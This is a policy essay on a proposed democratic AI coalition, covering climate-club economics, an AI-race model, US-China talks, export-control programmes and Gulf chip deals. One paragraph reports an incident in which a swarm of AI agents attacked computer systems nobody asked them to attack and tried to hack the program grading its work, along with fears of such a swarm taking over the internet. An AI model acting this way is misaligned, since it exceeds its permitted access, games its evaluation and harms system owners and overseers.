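Economists have studied a similar arrangement for climate policy. Every country gains when others cut their emissions, so each is tempted to let the rest pay. In a lecture reported in IIASA's *A new model for climate treaties* (2014), William Nordhaus described a voluntary club whose members accept a cost in return for benefits. Members charge a tariff on everything they import from non-members. His *Climate Clubs* (2015) found that without penalties for outsiders, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little, but that small trade penalties can hold together a large coalition with much deeper cuts.

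For example, a country that exports $100 billion a year to the club and faces a 3% tariff loses roughly $3 billion by staying out. It joins if the club's climate policy would cost less than that. Amodei's coalition works on the same principle, but the penalty for staying out is the loss of chips and other benefits instead of a tariff.

The coalition most resembles Nordhaus's climate club for countries that aren't trying to lead in AI. For a rival, the comparison fails. All members of the climate club benefit when another country joins and cuts its emissions. Military advantage is relative, so a coalition that admits China and shares its chips freely gives up the superiority that led China to join. Leaving is also easier in the climate case. A country that abandons its carbon tax can be burning coal at full capacity within months, whereas a country that disbanded its frontier AI companies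 might need years to rebuild them, so it has much more to lose if the others break their word.

The penalties also differ in what they cost the countries that impose them. A large importer can gain from a small tariff, which raises revenue and pushes foreign sellers to lower their prices, so members have little reason to stop charging it. An export ban costs the seller money every year. ASML and Nvidia would both earn more if their governments relaxed the rules, and each coalition member would profit from selling to China while the others held back. Amodei's coalition would therefore face free-riding, the problem Nordhaus set out to solve. Amodei addresses this by calling on allied governments to coordinate their controls, but he proposes no penalty for a member that defects.

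### Whether a coalition can govern a global technology

Jordan Ryan's reply to Amodei, published in the same month as the coalition plan, raises an objection that would apply even if the bargaining succeeded. A biological weapon designed with AI, or an AI system that escapes control, threatens people whether or not their government belongs to the coalition. Ryan argues that rules for such dangers need verification and legitimacy. Inspectors need access wherever the risks are, including in countries the coalition doesn't trust, and those who must obey the rules should have some part in writing them.

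Ryan finds it odd that Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons but leaves out the institutions of the nuclear age, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections, which covered rivals as well as friends. He also notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only once, as recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and poor cyberdefences leave many of them badly exposed. Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next major leap in AI. An international body would eventually certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

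Amodei's plan answers this by letting any country that meets the coalition's standards join. Ryan regards universal membership as a distant aspiration that doesn't shape the plan's design. He has a point about timing, because if Amodei is right that powerful AI is a year or two away, the most dangerous period could come while China is still outside the coalition, with no inspectors in its data centres. Open membership also leaves the founders to write the rules, which later applicants can only accept or reject.

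Ryan's alternative also has a timing problem. He acknowledges that talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work. He concludes that governments should start early, but a UN process at that pace would finish long after the technology it was meant to govern had arrived. A coalition could act sooner on the risks inside its own borders, which would cover a large part of the danger because most of the leading developers are American.

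### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments were meanwhile negotiating directly. During President Trump's visit to China in May, they agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They reached more specific agreements during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI Dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

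CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington moved to limit Chinese firms' rental of advanced chips abroad. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side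 has explained how this human involvement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

These agreements avoid the commitment problem by requiring very little. Neither government gave up any AI capability. A channel for incidents needs hardly any trust, because both sides benefit if a malfunction isn't mistaken for an attack. The understanding on military AI requires more but includes no known means of verifying compliance. The talks therefore offer some support for Ryan's view that rivals can agree on AI risks without first joining the same bloc, but they haven't produced the verification he considers essential.

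They fit the entente strategy less well. Washington is tightening the chip controls, as Amodei wants, but has not made China the offer meant to go with them. Trump's opposition to global rules would also make it harder for the United States to lead a coalition with common safety standards, unless he objects only to rules that include China.

The closest thing to a reward now on offer is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips. The H200 is a small reward compared with the cures and rapid growth that Amodei has in mind, and China might respond differently to a bigger offer. But Chinese buyers have mostly passed up chips better than those they can get at home, apparently to avoid depending on a supplier that could cut them off.

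## Whether the promise of benefits depends on a race

The bargain assumes that the democracies have benefits to share and that they are ahead when they share them. These are separate claims, one about what AI can do for people, such as curing diseases and making poor countries richer, and the other about who should build it first. Developers often make both together, and a reader persuaded of the first may accept the second without further argument.

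### What joins the two claims

People can believe either claim without the other. Tegmark expects great benefits from AI and opposes racing for it. Karp wants the West to win and says little about abundance.

The possibility that powerful AI could cure cancer is a reason to want it soon, but not a reason to want it before China has it unless China would keep the cure to itself or use the same technology to dominate other countries. Altman warned of such hoarding in 2024, but it looks unlikely while China is behind, wants customers and lets anyone download many of its models.

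The argument about domination is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace it to four assumptions. The first is that developers can soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most competent people at every mental task. The second is that whoever alone controls AGI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority to dominate the world. The third is that a country's security depends on who gains that advantage, and the fourth is that some rival is racing for it or soon will be. Medicine and economic growth only support the argument, as a reason for people to have AI early if it will do so much good.

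In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's medical forecasts do not depend on the coalition, which he introduces only when he turns to peace and government. There he links the benefits to the race, because the coalition would gain its advantage partly by "scaling quickly" and then distribute the benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes in one sentence that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he lists these two consequences as separate reasons against a pause.

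Anthropic rejects the image of a finish line, but it also writes in its *2028* paper that the outcome depends partly on "where the most capable systems are built first", and hopes for a "commanding lead" by 2028. These statements are compatible if, as the company believes, the next two years matter far more than later ones. But a government that accepted this would have much the same reasons to hurry as one that believed in a finish line.

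OpenAI sometimes argues for AI's benefits without pointing to a rival. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) begins with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, where it pumped water, kept food cold and provided evening light. The town would have gained just as much if another country had been electrified first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, the same post calls for an international body that could slow frontier development if needed. A month later, Altman again described a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI.

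### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability c and then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's speed is c − s, and the fastest team builds the AI. The AI works safely with probability s, where s is the winning team's level of safety. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms everyone equally.

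A team receives 1 if it builds a safe AI itself, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI. The number e, called enmity in the model, measures hostility. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and e is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower could overtake it by choosing just under 0.5. That would give the follower nearly a 50% chance of building a safe AI, worth almost 0.5 to it. Staying behind would be worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the follower would choose the lower safety level and win.

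To stay in front, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.6. The follower would then need to go below 0.3 to win, which would be worth no more to it than staying behind (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). The leader builds the AI, with a 40% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the follower's hostility, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead | Hostility (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
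|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

The units are artificial, and nobody knows how many months of real lead correspond to 0.3. A team with a lead of 1 could take every precaution and still tie with a rival that took none.

The model's most surprising result is that a race can become more dangerous when the teams know how capable they and their rivals are. Suppose capabilities range evenly from 0 to 1 and hostility is 0.5. Two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's will both take full precautions, because cutting corners improves their chance of winning too little to justify the risk. If both capabilities are public, the average chance of disaster rises to about 42%, because many of the races are close. Publishing test scores could therefore add to the danger. Inspections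 of safety practices are different, since they could show each team that the other isn't cutting corners.

### Whether a large lead buys time for safety

Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures, and make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. Aschenbrenner likewise wanted a lead large enough to give up part of it for safety. The model partly supports them. With hostility fixed at 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.3 to 0.5 eliminates the risk.

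Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results from safety evaluations. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence about misuse, but weaker evidence about who could keep control of a far more capable system, because refusing malicious requests is a different problem.

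Measures that increase a lead can also increase hostility. If the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.5 while hostility doubles from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 50%. A leader becomes safer only if its lead grows proportionally faster than its rival's fear of losing. Chip controls probably increase both, while talk of an "eternal 1991" can increase only the fear.

The promise of benefits could help here, because a rival that expected a fair share would mind losing less. In the last row of the table, where hostility is 0.3, a leader with a lead of only 0.3 can take full precautions. This gives the democracies a reason to make a believable offer while the race is still close. Amodei and Aschenbrenner, however, both have the democracies gain the lead first and offer the deal afterwards.

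A lead over China also doesn't reduce competition between American companies. In the model, a leader's caution depends on how far ahead it is of the nearest team, and Anthropic's closest competitors are American. OpenAI may fear an Anthropic victory less than the Chinese government does, but the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is also much smaller. A two-year national lead would therefore add little caution unless American companies agreed to use the time for safety.

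It's also unclear whether anyone would use the lead to make AI safer. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the American lead of 12 to 24 months is still growing in 2028, and democracies use the "breathing room" to set rules for AI. The company doesn't say how much of the lead those democracies would give up for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner took Washington's interest in safety for granted, when the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. The White House accord of September 2026 partly answers this objection, since Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators inside AI companies.

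### Whether seeking a lead starts a race that both sides lose

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark rejects an assumption that the model shares with the entente's supporters, that a team that takes every precaution will succeed. He argues that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If full precautions gave only a 20% chance of keeping control, even the leader with a comfortable lead of 0.5 would face an 80% chance of disaster. He calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either finishes. He thinks that if the United States pursued the entente, China would almost certainly do the same, and both would cut corners.

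The teams in the model can't decide against building the AI, which is the option Tegmark wants. He proposes going "full steam ahead" with "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, and holding back AGI until its makers can quantify its risks. Regulators already require this for jet engines, whose chance of failure must be below 0.0001% per hour. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as both did for medicines and aircraft, and then to press other countries to follow.

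Tegmark's plan separates the benefits from the race completely, provided that tool AI can deliver most of them. He points to the Nobel Prize for AI that predicts the structure of proteins. Amodei's medical forecasts, however, rely on millions of AI systems that plan and run their own research, and a narrow tool probably could not replace them. If Amodei is right, the most valuable AI is also the kind Tegmark wants to withhold, and people would die waiting for it. Tegmark accepts a delay of a couple of decades. As a commenter on his post pointed out, he and Amodei most need to settle whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than nearly permanent authoritarian rule.

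Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede more to the case for racing, but they also conclude that racing isn't in a country's own interest, because of what it does to safety work. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are useful only if a developer can stop after a bad result, which is hardest in a race. Passing laws and negotiating treaties also takes time, and better AI can't speed this up much.

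They also doubt that the winner would get the expected prize. An AI slightly better than a rival's may give no decisive advantage, and a large gap would be hard to keep. On a five-level scale of security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, too low to stop a determined government from stealing their models. They sum up the effect of these arguments with invented payoffs for a country:

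| The country | Its rival | Payoff as supporters of racing see it | Payoff after their objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | 3 | 3 |
| races | holds back | 4 | 3 |
| holds back | races | 0 | 0 |
| races | races | 2 | 1 |

The supporters see this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If the payoffs are revised to reflect the objections, racing and holding back are equally good against a rival that holds back, but racing is still better against a rival that races. A cautious government could therefore still choose to race.

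The case against racing depends on whether restraint changes what the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it does, because a country that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary. Under their payoffs, if racing makes the rival 90% likely to race, then racing is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Holding back is worth more only if it reduces the rival's chance of racing below 60%. They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so this calculation is an illustration. But it shows why they put so much weight on cooperation, with agreements that outsiders can verify and penalties for breaking them.

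In October 2026, Rendall and the same two philosophers described three dangers of a race. The United States could lose it, start a war, or win but lose control of its AI. They also point out that no government wants its rival to lose control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country could likewise share methods for controlling AI without waiting for a treaty, although some might also help a rival build better models.

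### Whether China is racing

The argument for racing is much weaker if the other side isn't racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examines the claim that China is racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. He concludes, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He finds no support for it in China's public statements or the available evidence on its investment. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise finds the zero-sum view particularly common among American policymakers and think tanks.

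Some of the evidence concerns both countries. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out that researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, that many developers published their models, and that governments invested relatively little in frontier AI. This doesn't look like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip rules, which is odd if its leaders think the country's survival depends on winning. They wrote before the tighter rule of November 2026.

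But China has large ambitions. Its 2017 national plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Chinese military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack and defence, and that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Amadori and colleagues. Anthropic says the Chinese army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

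This shows that China wants to lead in AI and use it for military power. It doesn't show a state programme to reach superintelligence first, and the Brookings account describes plans to put AI into factories, hospitals and schools. But a secret programme would leave little public evidence, and intentions can change quickly once a technology proves useful. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let whoever is ahead keep that advantage indefinitely. If Chinese leaders came to believe this too, his 2025 finding would be weak evidence of what they would do next.

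His finding weakens Anthropic's case less than Aschenbrenner's. Anthropic expects a long contest, so it needs to show only that China will stay close and use AI for repression, and there is good evidence for both. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a rival trying to reach superintelligence first.

### Race talk as an argument against regulation

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that the race story has produced a political belief that countries must give up safety rules to win, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that the US would otherwise lose to China. The Senate later removed the ban.

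Abiri thinks the sacrifice makes sense only if three things are true: moving faster for a short time produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers down a great deal, and arriving first without safeguards makes a country safer. He disputes all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. A country that removes its safeguards also exposes itself to cyberattacks, biological weapons and eventually AI that nobody can control.

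His third point is the strongest, because a biological weapon made with an American model would threaten Americans too. His comparison with cars is less convincing. Carmakers had years to adapt to emissions rules, while a safety test that delayed an AI model by three months would use up nearly half of a seven-month lead. Whether the test would justify that delay depends on what it could prevent.

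The criticism fits some developers better than others. OpenAI cited competition with China in 2025 when it asked for relief from state AI laws. Amodei has long asked for regulation, and Abiri borrows his division of AI's risks into near, medium and long term. Anthropic agrees with Abiri that fear of falling behind makes governments reluctant to regulate, but it concludes that the United States should get further ahead, while Abiri wants governments to stop believing the story of a race.

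### The calls for a slower pace

In January 2026 Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. On 12 September he called for companies to slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

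He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models would make an extra year or two very valuable. His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Some of this would need government support, because it raises legal difficulties.
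3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November he added an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Amodei kept democratic leadership as a condition. He promised that companies could coordinate their pace "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In the November essay he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wanted to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls". But he now wants the democracies to use some of their lead for safety, much as Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024.

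The size of the lead limits how much time American companies can gain by slowing down. If they are seven months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese companies keep theirs, the lead disappears in 14 months. By then the Americans would have gained only seven months, well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. Chinese developers who learn from American models would probably slow down somewhat too, which would make the lead last longer. To gain the full year or two, the democracies need either a larger lead or China's agreement, and Amodei is pursuing both. But the chip controls meant to secure a larger lead may make China's agreement harder to get.

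According to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably to the call for a slowdown. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, described the call as gaining support. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the AI industry should regulate itself. Karpf also noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. President Trump still described AI as a race, and Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

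Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He thinks Amodei should explain which capabilities matter, how large a lead would have to be, and how a slightly better model would overcome a rival's strength in factories, energy and engineers. He also sees a contradiction, because if AI becomes powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, it's hard to be confident that the leading country would still control it. Amodei answers that careful development, for which he needs the extra time, can make the risk of losing control very small.

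On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Four days later Anthropic's Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

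This proposal puts less weight on democratic leadership than Amodei's does. A company could pass a limit once it had safeguards, whichever country was ahead. But American companies that kept to the limits would lose their lead if Chinese developers ignored them, so OpenAI would have to choose between obeying a limit and staying ahead.

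## What has been offered to other countries so far

Amodei promises countries that support the coalition a share in the benefits of powerful AI. Such AI doesn't fully exist yet, so nobody could have delivered the cures or the 20% growth by now. But the US government and American companies have made smaller offers since early 2025, nearly all of them sales.

### The three-tier chip rule

In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, his administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to ration advanced chips across the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers:

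- Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries could each import about 50,000 of the best chips of the time by the end of 2027. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its allowance, and individual companies could apply for more.
- About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could get none.

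A country's tier did not depend on whether it was a democracy. India, Poland and Switzerland shared the middle tier with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), apparently because Biden's officials cared most about chips leaking to China. The rule let countries in the upper two tiers buy chips at the market price but gave them none for free.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it 18 months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that also limits chip rentals abroad by Chinese firms. The bureau notes that the government never enforced the tiers.

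Yet the November rule brings back some of the sorting. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to five friendly countries, unless the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. In Malaysia, one of the five, an American cloud company can therefore keep expanding without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

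Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department used a procedure that let it skip the usual public consultation. The rule took effect three days after the announcement, but data centres that already served Chinese firms got 90 days to obtain a licence.

### A menu of American packages

Trump replaced Biden's rationing with sales promotion. His executive order of 23 July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department launched that October, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The department now calls it the American SI Exports Program, because Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

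The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported that groups of companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026. The Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups on 16 November. Each group had to offer the whole AI stack, and American diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". The chosen companies get priority help from the US government, faster decisions on export licences and referrals for federal financing, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

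The buyer still has to pay, though a referral may lead to a loan from an American government lender. The programme makes few political demands. According to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), packages cannot include Chinese companies or technologies. That condition applies to sellers, so a country could in principle buy both an American package and a Chinese one, unless its chip licence forbade it.

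Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should treat the programme as economic statecraft, not as a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, one of the companies chosen, illustrates their concern. Its package consists largely of its own cloud service and AI agents, and the company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, is closer still to ordinary trade promotion because it lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering the full stack.

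### OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025, OpenAI began a programme called OpenAI for Countries (OpenAI, 2025). It offered to help governments build data centres, adapt ChatGPT to their languages and public services, and set up funds for local start-ups with money from both OpenAI and local investors. Partner countries would also invest in Stargate, the company's data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank, and so in what OpenAI called "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI aimed for ten partnerships in the first phase.

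OpenAI says the programme spreads "democratic AI", by which it means that people should be free to choose how they work with AI, governments should not use it to amass control, and companies should compete in a free market. A partner doesn't have to hold elections to meet this definition. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) lists the first partners in the programme's education branch, which include Estonia, Greece and Slovakia, but also the UAE, Jordan and Kazakhstan. Singapore joined them in May 2026.

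Chile joined OpenAI for Countries on 17 November 2026, with support from the American exports programme. OpenAI will explore training for civil servants and help for start-ups. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement is non-binding and sets no investment. Chile is a well-established democracy, yet its agreement is far smaller than the one OpenAI made with the UAE. The size of these partnerships seems to depend much more on a country's ability to pay than on its system of government.

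### Stargate UAE and the Gulf

In May 2025 the UAE, a federation of seven hereditary monarchies that allows no political parties, became the first partner in OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, enough to power roughly 400,000 to 500,000 of today's advanced chips. It is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus that the U.S. and UAE presidents unveiled that month. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States.

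The UAE is paying much of the project's cost, which will be $30 billion for the first gigawatt. In return for American chips, it also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42 and is therefore the coalition's main partner in the project, is also the country's national security adviser and the president's brother.

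OpenAI justifies the project partly by how many people could benefit. It says the data centre could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population, and Altman said that breakthroughs such as safer medicines could "emerge from more places". OpenAI also cites competition with China. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, says in Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) that he hopes to "lead as many countries as possible onto the U.S. rails". This is a reasonable argument for choosing the UAE as a customer, but it doesn't make the UAE's use of AI democratic.

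In 2019 Reuters reported that former American intelligence staff had helped the UAE government hack the phones of activists and journalists. OpenAI's own definition of democratic AI rules out government use of AI to amass control, but the company's announcement of Stargate UAE describes no way to check that the government complies.

The uses OpenAI has announced so far are more mundane. In one pilot, its models help Abu Dhabi officials check applications to import food against the rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment back to the rule behind it. The pilot was one of four agreements OpenAI signed on 2 November. Another, a five-year deal, will bring its models to government, businesses and schools across the UAE.

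In his January 2026 essay, Amodei ranks the actors whose use of AI worries him and puts non-democratic states that host such data centres third. He fears that one of these governments could seize a data centre and use the AI inside for its own ends. He considers this less dangerous than the threat from China because these states can run frontier models but can't develop them. The United States could then stop supplying new chips and models, but the captured models would keep running. Canada faced a similar problem when India used the CIRUS reactor, which Canada had supplied, to make plutonium for a bomb.

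In July 2025 Wired published a message in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf, although he disliked enriching dictators. He still opposed building large training clusters there, because he thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments control over part of the AI supply chain. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic two months later. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept Gulf investment, but they disagree about whether to build large training clusters in the region.

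Other critics fear that American chips and know-how will reach China through the UAE. The promise to cut AI ties with China addresses this concern only if someone enforces it. War has since added another risk, and a coalition that puts its computing capacity in the Gulf has to be able to defend it there. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE. According to The Straits Times, Emirati officials now plan to spread the project's later phases across several sites, perhaps with some facilities underground or inside mountains.

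The United States made another such deal on 23 November 2026, when it agreed to let Qatar, also a monarchy, import up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) allocates up to 100,000 of them to Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 to data centres that American companies run there. The department requires identity checks on customers and safeguards on physical and remote access to the chips. The conditions it announced don't restrict how Qatar's government uses AI on its own population.

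Even if the national company's 100,000 chips were no better than the H100 of 2022, they could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of this year's Claude models took fewer operations than that to train. Qatar lacks the researchers and methods to train such a model today, which supports Amodei's view that these states are a smaller danger than China. But methods can leak or spread, so this protection may not last as long as the data centres.

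The Qatar deal came one week after Washington imposed its new licence requirement on Brazil, a democracy of more than 200 million people. Qatar also needs American approval for advanced chips, and its strict security conditions may well make smuggling less likely. The two decisions fit a policy of keeping chips from China but are hard to explain as a policy of rewarding democracies.

### Pax Silica

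Pax Silica is a group of countries that cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals to finished chips. The State Department held its first summit on 12 December 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Israel, the UAE and Australia announced the Pax Silica declaration with the United States. India joined in February 2026. Ten more countries signed in June, bringing the total to 24, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). The European Commission signed for the European Union the same day, hoping for more secure supplies and new opportunities for European business (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

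Members mainly get joint planning and easier trade. In June the State Department announced Pax Pass, a platform for partners that ship valuable AI products through Panama, and in August it started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, as PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports. Membership doesn't guarantee access to chips. Singapore helped announce the declaration in 2025 but still faced a new licence requirement in November 2026.

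Pax Silica is the closest existing group to Amodei's coalition, because its members coordinate the supply chain he wants democracies to control. But he also wants members to require safety tests before companies release powerful models. Nearly three dozen countries have instead signed a separate AI declaration under Pax Silica that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The group therefore doesn't meet his safety condition, and because it admits the UAE, it doesn't meet his condition that members be democracies either.

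### The model withdrawal of June 2026

A country that depends on American AI needs to know that Washington won't cut it off. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls unprecedented.

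Anthropic switched both models off for all users, Americans included, presumably because it could not check everyone's nationality. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), the company said the government had given no specific details of its security concern. The government did not publish the order either, and foreign customers could not tell how long the interruption would last or what would end it. The order named only those two models, so customers could still use Anthropic's older ones.

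The government later allowed the release of Fable 5 to specific trusted partners, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. The model returned worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick explained that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

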